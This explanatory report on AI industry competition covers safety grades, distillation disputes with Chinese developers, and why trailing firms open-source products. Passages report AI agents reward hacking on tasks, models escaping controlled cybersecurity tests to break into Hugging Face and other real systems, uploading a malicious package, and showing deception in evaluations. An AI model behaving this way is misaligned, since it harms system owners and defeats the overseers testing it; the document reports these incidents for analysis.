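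Most of the variation came from HarmBench, which tests whether a model goes along with harmful requests. OpenAI scored 0.98 and xAI 0.40. Google and Meta scored almost the same, 0.65 and 0.66, despite the difference in their models' capability. Google's model had been at the frontier that June, while the failure of Meta's led the company to rebuild its AI group.

Anthropic and OpenAI also led in later tests. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI found the safeguards on their models much harder to break than those on SpaceX's and Google's, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

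The security company Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats on a task instead of doing the work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian article on the results, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and SpaceX's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

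Google's models cheated less often after the company returned to the frontier. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's best model when the company ranked seventh in early September, cheated in 62.8% of runs. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November after Google's return, cheated in 8.0%. But Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same month, cheated in 18.6%, so a company's position cannot be the only influence on cheating.

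The cause is also unclear. Even a trailing developer has commercial reasons to prevent its models from cheating, and better training methods could make a model both more capable and more honest about its work. In that case, trailing developers would score badly because they are less skilled, not because they chose to save time on safety.

### Google after ChatGPT

Following one company over time removes some of these complications, because its country and much of its culture stay the same. Google is the best example. It had developed capable chatbots before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 but had been reluctant to release them, partly because they could produce false or offensive answers.

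Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red". In January 2023, The New York Times reported in *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* that Google had proposed in an internal presentation to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products. Google also planned a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether its technology was fair and ethical.

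Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. In *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), the Bloomberg reporters Davey Alba and Julia Love described employees' complaints from before the launch. One employee called Bard a "pathological liar". Another found that its advice on scuba diving could lead to serious injury or death. Alba and Love reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, had overruled colleagues who judged Bard not ready. Gennai told Bloomberg that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who decided to go ahead with a limited, experimental launch.

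This is stronger evidence than the grades because the change followed a rival's success. Within two months of that success, Google was planning to accept more risk and shorten its reviews. But the evidence comes largely from leaked documents and unhappy employees, and the dangers of Bard in 2023 were bad advice and misinformation rather than anything catastrophic. Google also took the precaution of restricting access at first.

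Even after it had caught up, Google released its frontier model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before publishing a safety report on it, as TechCrunch noted in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). Falling behind may have led Google to rush, but close competition seems to have been enough to keep it rushing.

### Safety problems at the leading companies

Leading companies have also retreated from their own promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026), researchers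 who spoke to Huo also said that the leading companies were too focused on racing.

This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues predict for a leader with rivals just behind it. Another possible reason is that a promise to pause only becomes hard to keep once a company has dangerous capabilities. Leaders reach that point first, so they are the first to be tempted to rewrite their rules. Most trailing developers have either made no such promise or not yet had to keep it.

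The leaders' models also caused the most widely reported safety incidents of 2026. On 16 July, the AI platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous attacker had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). According to InternetUA, the models had escaped from a controlled test and were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

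Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. In a separate British government evaluation, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions online and showed signs of deception, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

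Meta and Google, which were behind at the time, confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. The number of known incidents is a poor measure of a company's safety, because companies that test and publish more also report more incidents. Still, the company with the highest safety score had some of the most serious failures.

A developer with a high safety grade may still be unable to contain its models, and more capable models are harder to contain. If recent lags persist, then within about two to seven months trailing developers will have models that can carry out similar attacks. In July 2026, most of these developers had weaker safety procedures than Anthropic and OpenAI, and some had published none.

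## Copying the leader

Imitation means reaching the same capability as a leader by using what the leader has already worked out. This is much less risky for a trailing developer than betting on untested research, because the method has already worked for someone else.

### How knowledge reaches followers

Trailing developers learn the leader's methods most openly from published research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and other developers have used it since. They also learn from staff who change employers and from gossip between researchers.

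A new product can help rivals even if its maker explains little about it, because it shows that the problem can be solved. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have needed half the computing power to train.

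The fourth channel is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower that distils a model copies its behaviour but may learn nothing about how the original developer built it.

### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. In the original technique, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 95% and "Sydney" 3%, the student learns both numbers. Companies that sell access to a model usually reveal only the text, so a competitor has to use a simpler method:

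1. The follower collects tasks in the areas where it wants to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning that led to them if it can get it.
3. It throws out poor answers, sometimes by asking the teacher to grade them.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining text, which makes the student more likely to produce similar answers.
5. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself and the training process rewards success.

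The reasoning is valuable because it demonstrates a method, while an answer alone gives only the result.

Distillation works less well as the student gets smaller. DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

Copying costs less than discovery mainly because most experiments fail. If a leader tests ten ideas at $10 million each and one works, the discovery costs $100 million. A follower that knows which idea worked pays $10 million, or $30 million if it needs three attempts to get the details right. Distillation also replaces training data that the follower would otherwise have to produce. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert compares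 distillation to buying extra computing power by the hour, which suits a company that cannot get enough chips.

### Why followers seldom invent first

Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up by being more efficient. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Efficiency closes such a gap only if it helps the developer with less computing power more, since a technique that both can use leaves the ratio unchanged.

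Scarcity pushes poorer developers to look for savings, and DeepSeek has found important ones. But laboratories spend most of their computing power on experiments, so a richer laboratory can test more ideas. Some inventions also help more in larger training runs. Richer companies can hire more of the best researchers too. Junior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of computing power, developed the modern transformer-based language model, scaling laws (which predict how models improve with size and data) and reasoning models.

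Copying the leader's inventions is easier than making them, but it takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept working. Leaders can copy too, especially from open-weight models. Epoch AI concludes that copying methods and distilling models probably shrink a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

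DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known test case. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and it came close to o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and speculates that o1 took ten times as many.

This fits the claim that richer developers invent and poorer ones replicate. It fits less well with the claim that a tenfold gap is too wide to cross, although Epoch AI allows for exceptions after a breakthrough as large as reasoning. DeepSeek's success also did not keep Chinese developers level with American ones. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, gives approximate readings of Epoch AI's capability index. The gap between the best American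 and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 when R1 appeared, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. We would expect it to widen if the leaders pulled ahead again by applying the new method with more chips. However, Epoch AI already knew about R1 when it made its argument, so the case illustrates the argument more than it independently tests it.

DeepSeek may also have used distillation to build R1. OpenAI accused it of extracting o1's hidden reasoning. If this is true, R1 is partly a copy of o1 itself, as well as of the idea behind it.

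### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In September, it made further accusations against seven Chinese developers (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*).

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September figure |
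|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers got access through resellers that opened accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' output, and kept some of them for training.

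Anthropic says it traced the first campaigns through network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But SCSP, which supports action against distillation, cautions that nobody has independently verified such counts. Anthropic also has a stake in these claims, since it competes with the companies and argued in February that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on chips.

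Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further. On 8 September they published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six developers and calls distillation the "core" of their strategy. Some of its details are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of those models came out after the original R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. Two of the eight, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025, when the agencies say this distillation ended.

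The agencies also claim, as the White House did in July, that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had become public only 15 days before K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). That is far too little time to train such a model from scratch, though it might allow some late adjustments. Anthropic's September report doesn't settle the matter, because it describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed mostly at the older Opus models, which Xian's reply doesn't address. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

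China's foreign ministry called the agencies' claims "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run Global Times, that the commerce ministry argued distillation is a neutral technique American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers. The ministry is right about the technique. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had published that model's weights, whereas the American accusations concern fraud and broken terms of service.

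### How much capability followers gained

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the benefit. Lambert estimated in February that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. The open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion in the equivalent stage of training. Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but Anthropic later gave a figure for DeepSeek that was 80 times as large and covered only two weeks, so that judgement is out of date. However, many of the exchanges never became training text, because the developers also used Claude to grade answers, clean data and write software.

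After Kimi K3 came out, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation was becoming less important. It is most useful for getting a model started in an unfamiliar area. Reinforcement learning, which depends on the model's own attempts, now accounts for more of its final ability. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise calls distillation "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress.

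Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the computing power needed by a factor of several, based on evidence it describes as patchy. Part of that evidence is Olmo 3, which beat similar open models with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of several techniques its developers used. Anthropic reports that its own research produced a significant improvement with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected.

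The most convincing test would be to train the same model with and without the copied data, but only the accused companies could do that for their own models. Until someone does, it is safer to describe copying as "a useful shortcut" than as "the core". Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would set some developers back only temporarily, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies that have their own data.

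### What copying does to risk

Copying makes a dangerous capability common sooner after it first appears. If a follower would need twelve months to develop a capability alone but six with copying, defenders lose half their time to prepare. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Ruberry reported that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled its Claude Mythos in this area. Epoch AI later estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months, which is at the short end of Amodei's range.

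Z.ai apparently sought this capability. Anthropic alleges that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers wrote hacking challenges and collected solutions to them from another American company's model. A follower may also acquire dangerous skills without seeking them. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model's general reasoning can improve a student model's abilities in biology and hacking even if the copied text contains little about either. Blocking requests on dangerous subjects would therefore not be enough to prevent this.

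A follower that copies the leader's capability may not copy its safeguards. If the follower sends the leader's model only programming tasks, the answers it trains on will contain no examples of refusals. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and block accounts, and these stay with the leader. The follower can build its own safeguards, so copying need not produce an unsafe model. But the Chinese developers' low grades for risk assessment give little reason to assume they will build them well.

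Strong safeguards can also protect against copying. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to models that its employees considered less well protected. Leading developers therefore have a commercial reason to improve their safeguards.

Leading developers also have a reason to keep models and findings to themselves. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google began hiding the reasoning of its Gemini models. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the public cannot use. This secrecy slows the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it also makes it harder for outside researchers to study how the strongest models reason and for rivals to learn from the leader's safety work. Commercial interests limit how far the secrecy can go,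 and Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will soon stop selling other companies access to its models.

### Whether a copier can take the lead

A common reply is that followers who rely on copying will always be behind. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued in September that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", ABC News reported. Copiers do have to wait for something to copy, and leaders can withhold their best work.

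But a model distilled from another can sometimes outperform it. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, probably in part because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A follower can also combine copied data with its own research. Epoch AI expects copying mainly to help followers catch up, but notes that a follower that has caught up needs a smaller advance of its own to overtake the leader.

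Even if a copier never takes the lead, a criminal can misuse a model that is six months behind the frontier.

A leader could also slow down more safely if its rivals depended on copying it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader hesitates to pause because its rival may catch up and keep racing. A rival that relied entirely on copying would soon run out of new things to copy after the leader paused. Developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot do their own research, so a pause by the leader would slow them but not stop them.

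## Why a company that is behind gives its product away

Some trailing companies give away expensive work, even though the leader can use it too. This can block a rival's patent, raise demand for something else the company sells, attract users and outside developers, or win over customers and recruits who would otherwise avoid the company. Evidence on all of these effects comes from patent races and the software industry, and it predates AI developers' publication of model weights.

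### Blocking a rival's patent

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time. To get one, the inventor must improve on the prior art, meaning what is already public, by more than an obvious step. Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, explains how a firm that expects to lose a patent race can use this rule against the leader:

1. The leader is developing a chip that is 10% faster than the best one available, which is enough of an improvement for a patent.
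2. The follower has a design that is 5% faster, which is not enough.
3. The follower publishes its design, which becomes part of the prior art.
4. Patent examiners compare the leader's chip with the published design and find the remaining improvement too small.
5. Nobody gets a patent, so the follower can use the technology without paying for a licence.

The follower has to publish enough detail for a specialist to reproduce its result, but it doesn't need a finished product.

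Parchomovsky illustrates the effect on profits with a dice game. Each firm can roll twice, at $1 a roll, and scores 1 or 4 points each time. To get a patent worth $20, a firm needs at least 6 points more than anyone has published, so it has to roll two 4s. A rival that rolled a 4 and a 1 can publish its 5 points. The first firm's 8 points are then only 3 above the published level, so it can't get the patent, and the firms share the market and earn $8 each.

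If the leader rolls a 4 two-thirds of the time and the follower half the time, allowing publication cuts the leader's expected profit from $6.11 to $4.16 and raises the follower's from $2.39 to $2.50. The follower gains little because it spends more on research to keep competing, and because the leader can block its patents too.

Lichtman, Baker and Kraus doubted in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (2000) that followers could often do this. American law at the time favoured the first firm to invent something, even if another firm published or applied first. A follower that still had a reasonable chance of winning might also destroy its own future patent by publishing. It could instead threaten to publish and ask the leader for a cheap licence. Parchomovsky thought such bargains would usually fail because a leader that agreed to one would attract threats from other rivals, many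 of them empty. Lichtman and colleagues replied that a follower could prove its threat was real by showing the leader the finished article.

A company that is behind in a patent race may publish its research even if it still wants the patent. Baker and Mezzetti (2005) argue in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* that publishing raises the standard an invention has to meet to be patented, which prolongs the race and can give the follower time to catch up.

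From March 2013, American patents went to the first inventor to file an application, so a rival could block a patent by publishing the invention at any time before the filing. Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, used this change as a test, comparing 821 companies before and after it. In fields where they lagged, companies filed fewer patents and published about 2.5% more scientific articles, relative to their other fields and to other companies. The increase in publishing was concentrated among companies short of money.

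A company that has stopped seeking patents in a field has less reason to keep its results secret, so some of the extra articles may not have been aimed at rivals. But examiners rejected more of the rivals' applications as already known or obvious, which suggests that some of the articles blocked patents. The measure of lagging is also rough, because it depends on how small a share of a company's own patents are in the field. IBM, for example, counts as a laggard in aircraft.

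The comparison with AI fails because a leading AI developer does not need a patent to profit from its model. It can keep selling access to a closed model whatever its rivals publish. In a patent race, a rival can block the leader's patent by publishing an inferior result, whereas an inferior AI model hurts the leader only if customers find it good enough to use instead. The leading AI developer can also release a better model a few months later, but an inventor cannot recover a blocked patent. The nearest equivalent in AI is releasing a free model that forces the leader to lower its prices, which can help a company that earns its money elsewhere.

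### Making a complement cheap

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one increases demand for the other. Printers and ink are an example, as are AI models and the computing power that runs them.

In an example with invented numbers, a unit of AI work requires $4 of model use and $6 of computing power. At the combined price of $10, customers buy 100 million units, and each $1 reduction in price adds 10 million. Two companies each supply half the computing power, which costs them $3 a unit. One leads in models, with 60% of model sales, and the other has 10%.

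The trailing company then publishes a model good enough to bring the price of all models down to zero. The combined price falls to $6, and sales rise to 140 million units. The results in millions of dollars are:

| Company | Model income before | Computing profit before | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader in models | 240 | 150 | 390 | 210 |
| Trailing in models | 40 | 150 | 190 | 210 |

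The trailing company gives up $40 million in income from models and gains $60 million from computing. The leader gains the same $60 million but loses $240 million, so it would not have made models free on its own.

The strategy works only if the free model is good. If customers still preferred the leader's model and its price fell by $1, the trailing company would earn $15 million more from computing but still lose its $40 million. The company would need the price to fall by about $2.67 to break even. The calculation leaves out the cost of training the model, which is reasonable if the company needed the model for its own products anyway.

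A chip maker gains in a similar way, because the extra computing requires more processors. A company that earns its money from advertising gains if free models lead people to make and look at more content. The company also avoids depending on a rival for technology that its own services need.

Lerner and Tirole (2002) argue that a company should release its code if the extra profit on a complementary product exceeds the profit it gives up on the code. They expect companies to be most tempted when they are too small to compete in the original market, or are lagging behind the leader and close to disappearing from it. They also expect companies to contribute too little to free software, because others share the benefit. In the example, a third company selling computing power would gain from the free model without paying for any of it.

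IBM's support for Linux is a good example. Linux is a free operating system, the basic software that runs a computer. Linus Torvalds began it in 1991, and programmers around the world improved it. In the 1990s IBM's operating system for personal computers, OS/2, lost badly to Microsoft's Windows. IBM also trailed Sun Microsystems in servers running Unix, the older system on which Torvalds modelled Linux. But IBM was still a giant in mainframe computers, business software and consulting.

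In December 2000, IBM announced that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. It paid programmers to improve the system and adapted its machines to run it, but kept its main database software closed. Customers who saved money on an operating system could spend it on IBM's other products. Early in 2002, IBM estimated that it had already recovered most of the money, though some of those customers would have bought from IBM anyway. But Linux did become a standard system for servers, which reduced IBM's dependence on Microsoft and weakened Sun.

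IBM gave away labour and some code, but not a product its income depended on. It also joined a project that already worked and had a community of volunteers, so it risked much less than a company that publishes its main product and hopes a community will form.

### Attracting users and outside developers

People can try a free product without asking anyone for a budget. If enough of them adopt it, other companies design their products to work with it, and it may become a standard. Lerner and Tirole add that universities can teach with open code, so graduates already know how to use it. Outsiders may also improve the code, because they need a fault fixed for their own work or want to show their skills to employers. Outside contributions work best when the software consists of modules that people can work on independently.

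Netscape counted on these benefits in January 1998, when it made its web browser free and promised to publish the source code (the instructions that programmers write) of the next version. *Anyone remember this?* (Baker, 2008) reprints the announcement. Netscape hoped that thousands of programmers would improve the browser and that the browser's users would become customers for its business software and website. It had little browser income left to lose, because browser sales had fallen from about 45% of its revenue in the last quarter of 1996 to about 13% a year later.

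Whether Netscape was behind depends on the measure. In January 1996, its browser, Navigator, had more than 80% of all browser use, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about 5%. Microsoft, then the trailing company, gave its browser away with Windows. By November 1997, Navigator's share had fallen to 55% and Internet Explorer's had risen to 36%, according to the antitrust findings in the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Success of Microsoft's Effort to Maximize Internet Explorer's Usage Share* (2006). Navigator still led in total use, but among people who started using a browser in the second half of 1997, 57% used Internet Explorer and 39% used Navigator.

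Giving its browser away helped Microsoft, which was behind, overtake Netscape, but price was only part of the reason. The court found that Microsoft had also improved Internet Explorer until most users saw little difference between it and Navigator, and had used its power over Windows to stop computer makers from removing Internet Explorer. When Netscape dropped its own price, it removed one disadvantage but did not weaken Microsoft's control of distribution. Navigator's share fell to around 50% by late summer 1998.

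Netscape (1998) reported more than 200,000 downloads of the code in the first two weeks. But Lerner and Tirole found that outside developers made only about two dozen postings in the first year. They blame the program's structure, which made it hard to change one part without disturbing the rest. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* found significant differences in structure between Linux and the first version of Mozilla, as Netscape called the open project.

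In *The Mozilla Project*, Baker, one of the project's leaders, recalls that at first only Netscape's own employees knew the code well enough to work on it. Late in 1998 they decided to replace the part that draws web pages, and they eventually rewrote almost everything. Jamie Zawinski, one of the project's founders, resigned after a year and wrote that open source was not "magic pixie dust" for a dying project, as Chalmers reported. According to *Netscape Embraces the Bazaar* (2000), the project took two and a half years to produce a browser fit for general use.

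The internet company AOL bought Netscape in 1999 and disbanded its browser team in 2003. Firefox, the browser that finally challenged Internet Explorer, came out in November 2004. Netscape's decision restored competition and gave the public a better browser, but too late to help Netscape.

Google did far better with Android, its operating system for phones. Google was behind when Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, because it had no phone software on the market. It announced Android that November and published the code in 2008, when the first Android phone went on sale. Phone makers could use the software without paying a fee, which attracted those that had no good competitor to the iPhone. As more Android phones came out, developers had more reason to write apps for them, and the apps helped to sell more phones. Android became the best-selling smartphone system around the end of 2010, and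 by 2013 it was on roughly four-fifths of smartphones shipped.

Android benefited less from outside improvements than from wide adoption. Google wrote most of the core system, while others contributed phones and apps. Android was also a complement to Google's main business, since people with smartphones search the web more and see more advertising. A company can give away the code and still keep a great deal of control. Google kept its app store and maps closed, and phone makers that wanted them had to accept its conditions, such as installing Google Search. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for some of these conditions.

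### Winning trust and recruits

A customer may avoid a small or unfamiliar supplier because it could fail, raise its prices or misuse the customer's data. A foreign supplier may also have to cut off service if its government and the customer's come into conflict. These worries matter less if the customer can run a copy of the product on its own machines and pay someone else to maintain it. A leader with a strong reputation has less need to offer this, so giving the product away is more valuable to a company that is behind.

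The licence has to convince outsiders that the company won't later close off what they contribute. Netscape at first proposed terms that would have let it use their improvements in a closed product. Lerner and Tirole report that programmers distrusted these terms, and Netscape changed them. Lerner and Tirole compare an open licence to licensing a technology to several manufacturers, which assures buyers that no single supplier can exploit them later.

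Openness also helps a company recruit. Researchers and programmers want other people to see their work, partly because it helps them find their next job. *The field factor* lists talent, reputation and trust among the reasons companies publish research, and notes that corporate publishing is especially common in fields such as biotechnology and AI. The same visibility makes it easier for competitors to hire a company's researchers and programmers away.

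Nokia's experience with Symbian shows that an open licence may not be enough to win trust. Nokia was the world's largest phone maker, and most smartphones sold in 2007 ran the Symbian operating system. But Nokia's software was designed for phones with buttons and was well behind the iPhone's on touchscreens. In June 2008, Nokia announced that it would buy the rest of the company behind Symbian and make the software free and open through a new foundation.

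The foundation did not finish publishing the code until February 2010. By then Android was free, newer and easier for many developers to work with. Samsung and Sony Ericsson gave up on Symbian later that year, and Nokia took back control of its development. In February 2011, Nokia chose Microsoft's Windows Phone for its future smartphones, and in 2014 it sold its phone business to Microsoft.

Android and Symbian were both free to phone makers, so price cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Software quality and the two-year delay probably account for most of the difference. Trust may also have mattered, because a rival that adopted Symbian depended on a system its largest competitor had long controlled. Google sold very few phones in those years and looked less threatening.

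These are famous cases rather than a representative sample, so they are weak evidence of how often giving a product away works. IBM and Google both had profitable businesses that could benefit from free software even if the software itself earned nothing. Nokia also earned money from phones, but those phones depended on the outdated software, and a free licence did not improve it.

### Why weights are harder to improve together

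A company that publishes model weights can hope for the same benefits, except that outsiders will find it harder to improve the product together. A programmer can fix a fault in source code by changing the lines that cause it, but a model's billions of weights act together, so there is usually no small group of them to correct. Outsiders normally change a model by training it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning.

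Fine-tuning can work very well for one purpose, but the results are difficult to combine. If one programmer fixes a browser's printing and another fixes its bookmarks, the project can usually accept both changes. If one group fine-tunes a model for medicine and another does the same for law, there is no reliable way to merge the two into one model that matches each in its own subject. Averaging the two sets of weights sometimes works and sometimes damages both skills. Groups can instead share small sets of additional weights, called adapters, but an adapter generally works only with the model it was trained for.

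Improvements to a model are also harder to check than changes to a program. A reviewer can read a change to a program and test the parts it affects. But further training in one subject can alter a model's answers in others, including its refusals of dangerous requests, so a careful reviewer has to test the whole model again.

Many developers publish the weights but not the training data or the full training method. Outsiders then have the finished model but cannot rebuild it, and few could afford the computing power even if they had the data. Changes that outsiders make to the weights do not carry over when the developer trains its next model from scratch, whereas a good correction to an open-source software project can stay in the code for years.

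Mozilla's programmers eventually rewrote their tangled code in cleaner parts. Nobody can yet do the same with the weights of a large model. Outsiders can still help by finding faults, publishing better training methods and writing programs that run the model on cheaper machines. The developer can use all of this in its next model, but so can its competitors, including the leader.

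## Open-weight models from trailing AI developers

A common claim is that AI developers publish their models' weights while they are behind and stop once they catch up. Model rankings in late 2026 seem to support it. Mozilla found that on 1 September the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index were closed and the next four were open-weight.

The histories of Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI only partly fit the claim. They are a better test of it than a ranking from a single day, which cannot show how a developer behaves when its own position changes.

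### Meta's changes of policy

Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023, when it was well behind OpenAI. It gave the weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them online within about a week. The licence for Llama 2, released that July, allowed commercial use except by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, its best model, which performed nearly as well as the leading closed models. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta did not depend on selling access to models and did not want to rely on a competitor's closed system.

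Meta was still publishing its best work when it was close to the frontier, but became more cautious a year later, when it was further behind. In July 2025, three months after the failure of Llama 4, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). According to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he told investors that Meta's thinking had not changed much, because it had never published everything it built.

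Meta's next step fits the claim better. Muse Spark, which brought Meta back near the frontier in April 2026, was its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Outside Meta's own products, only selected partners could use it. Fortune (2026) called this arrangement even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a group of models designed to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). On the same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay whose main argument was that concentration is the biggest AI risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gave a more commercial explanation, that AI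 had become expensive to run and businesses wanted control over their models.

Meta did not extend its open-weight policy to its best models. According to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), in early September Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, its strongest model at the time, but still planned to publish those of version 1.2. It launched Muse Wonder, a closed model, on 12 October and published Muse Spark Open on 15 October, The Straits Times reported in *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026).

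*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) argues that Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, it was two releases behind Meta's best model. Lambert ranked it above Z.ai's GLM-5.2 but below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were two to three months old. It was still the strongest American open-weight model at the time by a wide margin.

Muse Glimmer has a standard licence, Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Muse Spark Open has a custom licence with several conditions:

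- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- Companies that deploy it and make more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta.
- Users must follow Meta's acceptable-use policy.
- The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether another developer may train on them.

Companies may use the model internally. Lambert expects many users to ignore the other terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

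### Alibaba and Mistral closed models while behind

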